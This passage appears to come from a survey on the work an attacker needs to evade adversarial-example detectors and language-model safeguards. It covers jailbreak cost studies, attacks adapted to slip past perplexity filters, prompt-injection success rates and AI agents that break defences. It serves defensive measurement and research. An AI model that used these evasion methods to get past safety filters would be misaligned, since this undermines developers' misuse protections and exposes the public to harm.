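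A detector can pass the check and still be unsound. The detector by Roth and colleagues, one of the two that passed, was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues had beaten in 2020.

#### Existence and cost

The proof concerns whether evading examples exist, not how much work it takes to find them. A detector could have an evading example within the limit for every image, yet finding one could take at least a million times the baseline work. This detector would be very useful, but it wouldn't be robust in Tramèr's sense, so his construction wouldn't turn it into a robust classifier. The exhaustive search in his construction might find an evading example and return its wrong label.

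The 12 detectors could therefore all take a lot of work to evade, even if examples that evade them exist for most images. But their evaluations don't show this either, because most used attacks that ignored the detector. The earlier estimate suggests that an attacker could evade Miller and colleagues' detector with only about five times the baseline work.

### Can hardness theory supply a lower bound?

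A proof that every possible attack takes a lot of work would remove the need to guess what attackers will invent. Cryptographers can often prove something close to this, that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving a mathematical problem that has resisted decades of effort.

#### A constructed problem that is infeasible to attack

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classification problem with this property. Each input contains data, a short digital signature and a key for checking the signature. Producing a valid signature requires a second, private key, which the attacker doesn't have. The system classifies the data if the signature is valid and otherwise rejects the input.

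An attacker can find a small change to the data that would fool the classifier, but the old signature won't match the new data. Guessing a valid 128-bit signature can take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, and as with a cipher key, a nearly correct guess doesn't help. The attacker also can't replace the checking key with their own, because the input stores it in an error-correcting code and replacing it would mean changing more bits than the limit allows.

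Examples that evade the detector exist close to the original inputs, but finding them is infeasible as long as the signature scheme is secure. The detector's work factor is enormous, and there is a good argument that no attack takes less work.

But the argument depends on the signature, and ordinary photographs don't have one. A camera could sign its pictures, and a system could then reject any that someone had altered later, but that wouldn't help a service that accepts unsigned pictures. Garg and colleagues leave open whether practical problems such as image classification could benefit from computational hardness.

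They also show why an unconditional proof would be so difficult. Suppose someone proved that attackers with unlimited computing power do significantly better against a classifier than any efficient attacker can. Under mild conditions, this would give a way to generate logic puzzles that nearly always have a solution but that no efficient program can solve. That would settle the P versus NP problem, which is still open. This obstacle applies to gaps that keep growing as the inputs get larger. A fixed work factor of 200 is a much weaker claim, but none of these results gives a way to prove it for a real detector.

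*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) describes a setting where computational hardness can't help. If inputs consist of n statistically independent parts and the classifier already makes some mistakes, an efficient attack can get almost every input misclassified by changing roughly √n of its parts, on the order of 100 out of 10,000. This doesn't settle whether hardness can help for images, whose pixels are far from independent, and the result concerns classifiers without a detector.

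#### Hard in the worst case, easy on average

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that attacking a common type of neural network is NP-hard. A fast method that always worked could also be used to solve a huge range of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so that finding an adversarial example means finding values that make the formula true. Networks built from formulas that are extremely hard to satisfy are therefore extremely hard to attack.

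But real classifiers aren't built to encode difficult formulas. In the same paper, Marro and Lombardi ran seven standard attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They also used an exact solver to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. On average, the best perturbation from the seven attacks was 2% to 5% larger than the smallest possible one.

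These percentages measure distance, not computation, but the running times also suggest that near-optimal attacks can take little computation. The exact solver and a thorough version of the seven attacks took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, including test runs. A faster version of the seven attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer and came about as close to the optimum as the thorough version. The comparison leaves out the images for which the solver couldn't confirm the best answer (an average of 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10), and those may be the hardest. The networks were also tiny and had no detectors. Still, we can infer very little about the work factor of a particular detector from a proof that the hardest cases are infeasible.

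Marro and Lombardi also describe a detector that is harder to evade than to run, at least in the worst case. It uses an exact attack to check whether any perturbation within ε would change the label of the image it receives, and flags the image if so. No attacker can evade it with a perturbation of ε or less, because the original image is then within ε of the altered one and has a different label, so the check will find a change of label.

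With a larger perturbation, the attacker has to find a misclassified image whose label stays the same everywhere within ε of it. Checking one candidate requires solving the same hard problem that the defender solves for each image. Under a standard conjecture, finding a suitable candidate is even harder.

However, the detector also flags every clean image whose label a perturbation within ε could change. In Bakiskan and colleagues' tests, PGD with a limit of 8 brightness levels reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to zero, so at that limit the detector would reject nearly every clean image. The detector therefore needs a classifier that is already robust. The exact check is also far too slow for large networks. The defender could replace it with a quick standard attack but would lose the guarantee, because that attack can miss a label change that the exact check would find.

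### Costs that fall after the first attack

A work factor that is accurate for one image can still overstate the work needed to attack many, because the attacker may be able to reuse a perturbation, a finished image, a trained network or a program.

Some perturbations work on many different images. Suppose an attacker uses 100,000 gradient computations to find one perturbation that gets 40% of images past both the classifier and the detector. Applying it to 10,000 images yields 4,000 evading examples at an average of 25 gradient computations each, plus a little computation to check the images. Searching separately for each image might have taken 2,000 per image. The same method would also reduce the computation needed to attack the undefended classifier, so the work factor may fall by less than the computation needed to evade the detector.

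Attackers can also craft examples on a substitute and use them against the real system. In Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests, 90% of the images crafted on a copy of the randomised detector also fooled the original, so an attacker would need about 1.1 images per success. If several companies use the same detector, one substitute may work against all of them. Reusing a published evading image takes even less work, because anyone can submit it to a system that uses the same classifier and detector.

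A trained generator such as Tricker, like a reusable perturbation, replaces a high marginal cost with a fixed cost. The savings depend on how many examples the attacker wants. Suppose fooling the undefended classifier costs one cent per image. With the detector, an existing general-purpose attack costs $6 per image. A specialist could design a better attack for $10,000, after which each image would cost five cents. An AI agent might design the same attack for $100.

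| Evading examples wanted | Cost without the detector | General-purpose attack | Specialist's attack | AI agent's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 | $6 | $10,000.05 | $100.05 |
| 100 | $1 | $600 | $10,005 | $105 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $60,000 | $10,500 | $600 |

For one image, the general-purpose attack has the lowest work factor, 600, whether or not the attacker can use the agent. For 100 images, the lowest work factor is still 600 if the only alternative is the specialist, but it falls to 105 if the attacker can use the agent. For 10,000 images, it is 105 with the specialist and 6 with the agent.

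The agent's price is hypothetical, but it matters whether a program can design attacks at all. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could replace a person who adapts the attack to each defence. AutoAttack, the best automatic attack at the time, had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied. It only partly broke two that they had broken completely, and it couldn't be applied directly to detectors. But AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks, whereas an agent based on a language model can read a defence's code, write a new attack, run it and revise it.

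*AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that Carlini, Rando and colleagues released in early 2025, measures how well AI agents can break defences against adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those taken from real research code. Another, using a stronger language model, broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so current agents would probably break more. The benchmark doesn't measure how much each adversarial example costs once a defence is broken.

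Defenders can use the same agents to look for cheaper attacks before they publish a work factor. At the prices in the example, they could run 100 automated attempts for the cost of one specialist. If the attempts fail, they have better evidence that the work factor is high, although 100 runs of the same agent may all miss the same idea.

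## The cost of getting past safeguards on language models

Companies that run large language models have a similar problem with text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it is supposed to refuse, such as a request for instructions for making a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse these requests. Many also run filters that check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and block anything that looks harmful.

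An attacker therefore has to get the model to answer without any filter blocking the exchange, just as they would have to fool both an image classifier and its detector. An output filter makes this harder because it checks the model's answer, which the attacker controls only indirectly. The answer must also be useful, and early research found that jailbroken models often gave worse answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer evidence that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

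The formula for discarding and retrying gives a rough estimate of how much work a filter adds. Kumari reports in *Explained* (November 2026) that Anthropic's filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. An attacker who picked prompts at random from that set, and would accept any answer, would need about 23 attempts per success instead of 1.2, or about 20 times as many. An attacker who adapted the prompts to the filter might need far fewer. But most attackers don't have a copy of the filter, so they have to test their prompts on the company's servers, where each failed attempt may get their account closed.

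### Why text has no natural perturbation limit

An attacker who alters a photograph usually has to keep it looking like the original, and the perturbation limit roughly enforces this. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer from a language model writes the whole prompt, so there is no original to preserve and it doesn't matter how strange the prompt looks to anyone else.

Counting changed words or letters would be a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding two letters to "the mixture is safe" gives "the mixture is unsafe", which means the opposite, while someone can rewrite a whole paragraph without changing what it asks for.

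Papers on jailbreaks report different combinations of running time, number of queries, prompt length and how natural the prompt sounds, so their results are hard to compare. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with image research, which quickly settled on limiting the distance between the original and altered images.

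Without a limit on the prompt, researchers usually limit the attacker's computation, money, working hours or attempts instead. For example, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a December 2026 test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model processes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 94.3% of the time against the least resistant. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 650 attempts per success against the first model and 6 against the second. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the first figure is probably too high.

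### Perplexity filters and equal computation

Some automated attacks produce prompts that look like gibberish. In 2023, researchers proposed a simple filter to catch them. It uses a language model to calculate a prompt's perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is, and rejects the prompt if its perplexity is too high. According to Boreiko and colleagues, only Jain and colleagues (2023) also designed attacks to evade the filter. Those attacks rarely succeeded, even against Vicuna-7B, a model without safety training, so the filter looked like a serious obstacle.

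Boreiko and colleagues reached a different conclusion with stronger attacks. Their own filter doesn't need a language model. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) occurred in a collection of about a trillion tokens. From these counts they estimated P(b | a), the probability that token b follows token a. For a stretch of eight tokens, w₁ to w₈, the perplexity is

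(1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇))^(1/7)

If every token has a one in 100 chance of following the one before it, the perplexity is 100. The filter rejects a prompt if any eight-token stretch has a perplexity of 38,276 or more. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

They then adapted five existing attacks to satisfy the filter and ran them against ten open models. The table shows average success rates.

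| Attack | Original attack, no filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The filter stopped nearly all of the original PRS and GCG prompts, so a test without adapted attacks would have made it look extremely hard to evade. Adapted PRS still succeeded far more often than AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, which are designed to write natural-sounding text. It succeeded 95% of the time on Vicuna-13B, a larger relative of the model from 2023.

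The filter had its largest effect on PRS with Llama2-7b, where it lowered the success rate from 82% to 63%. If each attempt takes the same amount of computation, an attacker who will accept any answer needs 30% more computation per success. Some differences in the results are probably noise. On one model, for instance, PAIR did slightly better with the filter than without it, although an extra condition can't improve the best possible attack.

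Boreiko and colleagues also plot each attack's success rate against the total FLOPs it used, which allows a fair comparison between attacks that make a few long runs and those that make thousands of short ones. On safety-trained models, the adapted attacks succeeded less often than the originals for the same computation. On Llama2-7b, no attack they tested reached 80% success with the filter, so the filter's work factor at that rate is unknown and may be infinite.

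Boreiko and colleagues had another reason to choose a filter that takes so little computation. If the protected language model calculated the perplexity itself, an attacker would have to run it on every candidate prompt. Attacks would then take much more computation, but perhaps only because each check was slow. The researchers warn that this could produce "obfuscated security" instead of real robustness. The extra computation would still hinder an attacker who had to run every check, but as with slow image detectors, it might shrink once someone found a quick approximation.

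### What FAR.AI paid for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, measured the cost in dollars. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested leading models through the paid interfaces that customers use. They collected 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

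They built their attacks from 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. Running all 1,500 on every request would have been too expensive, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72.

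| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The first two costs are the total spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, so the search must have cost about $3,700 in total for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. On Grok, about one in 16 random attacks was a universal jailbreak, compared with three in four of the expert's attacks. The dollar figures don't include the expert-guided attacks or the work of building FAR.AI's tools.

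#### One set of tests, three prices

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average cost of $24 for Grok's cyber domain. In the full report, Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably. This estimate treats near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery. It is $206 for the same domain if the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests before paying for a full test, and $954 if they fully test every candidate.

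Early screening saves even more in Gemini's cyber domain, where it cuts the estimate from about $6,200 to $581. Both estimates are for the same safeguards and differ only in the efficiency of the search. Timm and colleagues found that different assumptions changed the dollar amounts but not the order of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

#### Errors in judging success

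A program can check whether an image classifier gave the wrong label, but someone has to judge whether an answer helps with a harmful request. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a perfect judge would solve the jailbreak problem, presumably because a developer could use it as a filter.

Timm and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when three automated evaluators agreed that it was. They compared these verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. This method wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed successes at the same rate for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

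In biology, the evaluators missed a third of successful attacks. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would score only about 67% and wouldn't count as universal. The errors can't have been spread that evenly, because the same method found ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, an older model. But random search found none in biology on any of the four models in the table, and that may be partly due to the evaluators' errors rather than the safeguards. The evaluators also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so some of the successes may have been useless to an attacker.

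#### Absolute costs

These prices aren't work factors, because FAR.AI had no copies of the models without safeguards. An attacker with such a copy would ask for what they wanted directly, so the baseline would be the price of one query.

Suppose a query costs five cents. An attacker who spends $58 to find a jailbreak and wants only one answer pays more than 1,000 times what that answer would cost without safeguards. If the attacker wants 1,000 answers and the jailbreak works on 75% of requests, they pay $58 for the search and about $67 for queries, compared with $50 without safeguards, so the work factor is 2.5. If the search costs $14,200 instead of $58, the work factor is about 285.

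An attacker who wants only one answer may be able to get it by repeating the request, without a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also submitted every request ten times with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once for 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol for one each, and Claude Fable 5 for none.

### What "over $14,200" means

The searches of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were censored runs, since they ended without a success. The $14,200 is a statistical estimate based on the "rule of three", not the amount FAR.AI spent on them. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 of the attacks in the pool would work. Someone drawing attacks at random would then need at least 334 on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues multiply a minimum like this by the cost of testing each attack.

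They describe the result as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but the calculation gives a minimum for the average cost, and some attackers will succeed for less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 attacks work, an attacker who spends a tenth of the average has about a 10% chance of finding one that works, and an attacker who spends half has about a 39% chance.

The bound also applies only to this search method. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that repeatedly adjust a prompt in response to the model's answers, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. They acknowledge these attacks can work especially well against the most robust models. An attacker who used one wouldn't be drawing at random from FAR.AI's pool, so the 95% confidence wouldn't apply.

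AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak for one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, that obtained help with cyberattacks. This is consistent with FAR.AI's bound, which didn't rule out success by other methods. FAR.AI's test is good evidence that simple combinations of known techniques work much less often on these two models than on Grok and Gemini, but it doesn't show that breaking them costs $14,200.

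The same bound appears for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search also found nothing. The bound can't be used to rank the models that share it.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert time for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

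This ratio compares two systems that both had safeguards, so it isn't a work factor either. A work factor in expert hours would mean little here, because an expert needs almost no time to get an answer from a model without safeguards. Dividing by a number close to zero could make even a weak safeguard look impressive.

The two times also include different kinds of work. For the first system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so someone else had done the one-time work of discovering it. For the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which the institute expects would have taken a novice far longer than seven hours.

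Protection varies between subjects as well as between systems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, puts the time needed to get past safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that quoted only the first figure would mislead people about its safeguards as a whole. The institute also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. It attributes differences in resistance mainly to the effort companies put into their defences.

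By the time of its report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Those systems date from October 2025 or earlier. Timm and colleagues write that in recent tests by their team and others, the strongest models' current safeguards were much more robust than earlier ones, though still imperfect.

### Rating discovery separately from severity

The difficulty of finding a jailbreak does not reliably show how much harm it can do. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

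| Score | Category | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | No better than existing tools | Close to a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | A skilled person must guide it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Needs a great deal of money, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

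The system combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. A jailbreak that is easy to find but offers nothing beyond existing tools therefore doesn't get a high rating.

Ease of discovery roughly corresponds to the attacker's fixed cost, and ease of deployment to the marginal cost. Separating them is useful because either can change without the other. If someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop, its discovery score could immediately rise from near 0 to 3, but a skilled person might still have to guide every use.

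Scores on a four-step scale can't replace measured costs, since a step from 1 to 2 may not represent the same increase in effort as a step from 2 to 3. A jailbreak's score for capability gain may also fall as attackers' other tools improve, even if neither the jailbreak nor the safeguard has changed. The Forum is accepting comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

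## Judging a defence that makes attacks dearer but does not stop them

An attack pays when its expected gain exceeds its cost. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, turn this rule into a formula. In slightly different notation, an attacker who makes N attempts can expect a profit of

N · [s · G − (1 − s) · L − m] − F

Here s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, G is the gain from a success and L is the loss from a failure. Each attempt costs m, and F is the fixed cost of developing the attack.

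Suppose that fooling an undefended classifier costs one cent and that a detector raises this to a dollar, a work factor of 100. Suppose also that the attack never fails and has no fixed cost. One attacker posts banned advertisements and earns five cents from each. Another uses an altered document to obtain $1,000 by fraud.

| Attacker | Gain per success | Profit without the detector | Profit with the detector |
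|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | $0.05 | $0.04 | −$0.95 |
| Fraudster | $1,000 | $999.99 | $999.00 |

The detector deters only attackers who gain between one cent and a dollar per success, so it stops the advertiser but barely affects the fraudster. A work factor of 6 would have been enough to stop the advertiser. Even a work factor of 10,000 would leave the fraudster with $900.

The cost of fooling the undefended classifier matters just as much. If it is a hundredth of a cent, a work factor of 100 raises it to one cent, and the advertiser still earns four cents per picture. Defenders therefore can't use a work factor to judge whether attacks will stop unless they also know the absolute cost and the attacker's gain.

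The loss from a failed attempt can deter attackers even when the cost of computation doesn't. If a fraudster gains $1,000 when a fake document passes the detector and has a 5% chance of getting caught, the fraud loses money on average once the penalty exceeds about $19,000. But a fraudster with a copy of the detector can check the document offline first. If that lowers the chance of getting caught to 0.1%, the penalty has to be nearly $1 million.

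Researchers rarely have figures for all these terms. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020), which studies forgeries presented to biometric scanners, includes the cost of an attack in its payoff formula but sets it to zero because measuring it was outside the study's scope. Assuming zero cost is safe for a defender, but the formula then can't show any benefit from making attacks more expensive.

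### Raising the cost as a form of security

Many security specialists would say that practical security means raising the attacker's cost. Safes, locks and passwords can all be beaten, but people use them because most thieves give up when the work exceeds the reward. On this view, a detector that can be evaded is still useful if it deters every attacker who would gain less than a dollar, and several such defences together may deter many more.

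Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives a theoretical reason for accepting a defence that makes attacks harder but does not stop them. He argues that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that block forbidden requests to an AI system) can stop every adversarial prompt. His proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

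The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of some forbidden prompts. Suppose a checker could verify it for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a prompt the checker verifies, and output it. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. But it outputs a prompt that only programs longer than n bits can output, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt when n is large.

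Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This step seems weak, because the statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. Nothing would evade a filter that blocked every prompt, though such a filter would be useless. Experience better supports the practical claim that useful filters always miss something. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

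Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts, so finding them could still take a lot of work. *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, a June 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, quotes him as aiming for a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends that defenders constantly search for new attacks, update the guardrails to block them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly from attacks that succeed. An update can make an old prompt useless, forcing the attacker to search again.

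### The case against a constant factor

The opposing view is that multiplying the attacker's cost by a constant delays attacks only briefly. A work factor of 100 provides fewer than seven bits of security, which a cipher designer can add with very little extra computation. Computation also gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, the cost of the advertiser's attack would fall from a dollar to below five cents in about nine years, making it profitable again. After about 13 years, evading the detector would cost no more than fooling the undefended classifier does today, even though the work factor would still be 100.

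A better attack can have the same effect much sooner, as happened to Blacklight within three years.

Some attackers also need only one success. A defence that makes a one-cent attack 100 times more expensive adds 99 cents to the price of a fraud, and the fraudster pays it once. The problem is worse when any one of many attackers could cause a disaster. If a defence deters 99% of 1,000 would-be attackers, ten remain, and a single success by any of them may be enough.

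Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, argue that the defender usually has to do more computation than the attacker. Training a classifier takes longer as the dataset grows, whereas an attacker may need to alter only one input. They doubt that a defender in this position can keep up by retraining.

### Successes, budgets and repairs

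People who accept the same measured work factor could still disagree about a defence's value because they have different attackers in mind. Even a modest factor can make an attack unprofitable for someone who needs thousands of successes, since they must repeat the extra work for each one, but it may not deter someone who needs only one.

The attacker's budget matters too. Someone with $50 can't carry out a $500 attack, however profitable it would be. A government might spend millions on an attack that earns no money. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that finding and exploiting unknown flaws in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a nation state. He thinks language models are harder to protect because there are practically unlimited ways to phrase a harmful request.

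The speed of repair matters mainly for attacks with a high fixed cost. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) calculates the value of an attack on ordinary software as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack. That cost is often high, so attackers without an especially rich target have to reach many victims to make a profit. A defender who repairs the flaw early can stop them before they reach enough.

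Suppose an attacker spends $10,000 developing a way past an image detector. Each image then costs five cents and earns 25 cents, so the attack breaks even after 50,000 images, or 50 days at 1,000 images a day. The attacker loses $4,000 if the defender blocks the attack after 30 days, but makes $8,000 if the defender takes 90 days.

This advantage shrinks if attacks become cheap to develop. If an AI agent could design the same attack for $100, the attacker would break even in half a day and, if the repair took 30 days, would make a profit of $5,900. An attacker who needs only one image may also finish long before any repair.

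Vassilev's aim is therefore realistic for bulk abuse, as long as defenders notice new attacks and respond quickly. A defence that makes attacks harder without stopping them offers much less protection against well-funded attackers, or where a single success does serious harm.

### What the defence costs the defender

A detector can deter attackers and still cost more than it saves. The service described earlier receives a hundred adversarial pictures a day and wrongly flags 10,000 harmless ones. If each false alarm costs ten cents in staff time and annoyed customers, false alarms cost $1,000 a day. Even if the detector stops all hundred attacks, they would have to do at least $10 of harm each, on average, to justify that expense.

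Running costs can be higher still. The slow purifier described earlier would need more than 200 graphics cards to handle a million images a day. At $2 per card per hour, that is at least $9,600 a day, or $96 for each attack.

However, attacks might be rare only because the detector is there. If the service would otherwise receive a million abusive pictures a day, the $1,000 spent on false alarms comes to a tenth of a cent per attack prevented. The defender needs to know how many attacks would happen without the detector, and can't learn that by counting today's attacks.

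Samsinger and colleagues calculated how common attacks must be for one well-known defence to be worthwhile. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial images made it more resistant to attack but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The ordinary classifier therefore gave more correct answers unless at least 17% of the images were adversarial. This threshold assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If an error on an adversarial image did ten times as much harm as one on a clean image, the threshold would fall to about 2%. For a detector, the defender can do the same calculation with false alarms in place of lost accuracy.

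They also model the decision as a game between attacker and defender. If nobody attacks, the defender is better off without the defence, but switching it off may bring the attackers back. In some cases, the best strategy for each side is to choose at random between its options. For instance, a defender might run an expensive detector on a random sample of inputs.

Making a system harder to evade can also produce more false alarms. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) trained classifiers to account for how hard it is for an attacker to change each input feature. The best one raised the cost of evasion by a factor of 10.6, where cost measures the difficulty of changing features, not the computation needed. Training the classifiers to withstand larger changes generally reduced their accuracy and raised their false-positive rate, and in one group of models it also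 lowered the cost of evasion.

#### Retraining

Many defenders respond to a new attack by adding the altered inputs it produces to the training data. Meyers and colleagues tested this on support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier than a neural network. They attacked a classifier, labelled the altered inputs as malicious, retrained it on the larger dataset and repeated the cycle up to 20 times. The average error on ordinary inputs rose from 0.02% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing between two classes. A strong attack on the retrained classifier still took only milliseconds.

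These attacks could change every feature by up to one standard deviation, which may be enough to turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Retraining on such inputs could confuse any classifier, so a detector facing smaller changes might do much better. The experiment is stronger evidence that running an attack for longer isn't the best way to improve it, because the error an attack caused correlated less with its running time (0.18) than with the size of its steps (0.54).

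#### Training time against attack time

Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, propose a measure that compares the defender's time directly with the attacker's:

TRASH score = training time per sample / expected time until an attack succeeds

Meyers and colleagues estimate attack time with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live and engineers use to study how long machine parts last. It suits attack times because it can use censored runs. They consider a model broken if its score is above 1, which means that attacking it takes less time than training it on one sample.

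One study tested image classifiers called ResNets, with between 18 and 152 layers, against six attacks. Every version did very badly against PGD and a fast gradient attack. Deeper networks survived slightly longer, mainly because each prediction took more time, which slowed each step of the attack. The extra depth didn't make the networks much more robust, and it increased training time far more than survival time.

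The TRASH score can be misleading about a detector. Suppose a defender trains a classifier for ten hours on 50,000 images, or 0.72 seconds per image. In Li and colleagues' tests, an attack took 0.36 seconds per image without their detector and 14.4 seconds with it. If training the detector took no extra time, adding it would reduce the score from 2 to 0.05. A broken system would then appear sound, even though the attack still succeeded on every image.

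A work factor based on average attack time can be calculated from two TRASH scores:

work factor = (score without / score with) × (training time with / training time without)

In the example, this gives 40. But a single score can't show how much work a detector adds, because it has no baseline. It also leaves out the attacker's gain, so a score below 1 doesn't mean an attack is unprofitable.

The published tests provide little evidence about detectors. The only defence of this kind that they included withheld an answer when the classifier's confidence was too low. Meyers and colleagues didn't test a separate detector of adversarial examples, and they left out retraining because it took too long.

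Comparing training time with attack time is most useful when a defender has to retrain repeatedly. If each retraining takes ten hours and attackers adapt in ten minutes, the defender will be behind most of the time. Hardware prices also affect this comparison. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) extends the TRASH score to hardware costs and reports that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy. But an attacker with a copy of the model can run it on different hardware, so slowing down the defender's machine may not slow down the attack.

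### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker doesn't have to evade the detector if there is a cheaper way to get the same result. If evading it costs a dollar and a rival service without a detector will accept the same picture for a cent, the advertiser will probably use the rival. The first company then keeps banned advertisements off its own service, but the public sees as many of them as before.

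An attacker may be able to reach the same goal without an adversarial example. Suppose a fraudster can either alter a document to fool a classifier or bribe a clerk for $500. Once evading the detector costs more than $500, raising that cost further won't stop the fraud. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that such alternatives often make adversarial attacks unnecessary. It also considers white-box attacks generally impractical because they require so much information about the system, and suggests that this is why people had rarely seen adversarial attacks outside the laboratory. These arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how many attackers switch methods when a defence gets stronger.

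A defender protecting one system can ignore attackers who leave, but a regulator trying to reduce fraud overall has to compare the effort of evading the detector with that of the easiest alternative.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

Like a safe, a detector that delays an attack is useful only if someone responds before the delay runs out.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes this response time in a broader calculation of risk. A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use, according to a UK Ministry of Defence definition quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In the example, an AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, and the developer has to show that the safeguards keep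 the added risk below a chosen threshold.

#### From evasion time to risk

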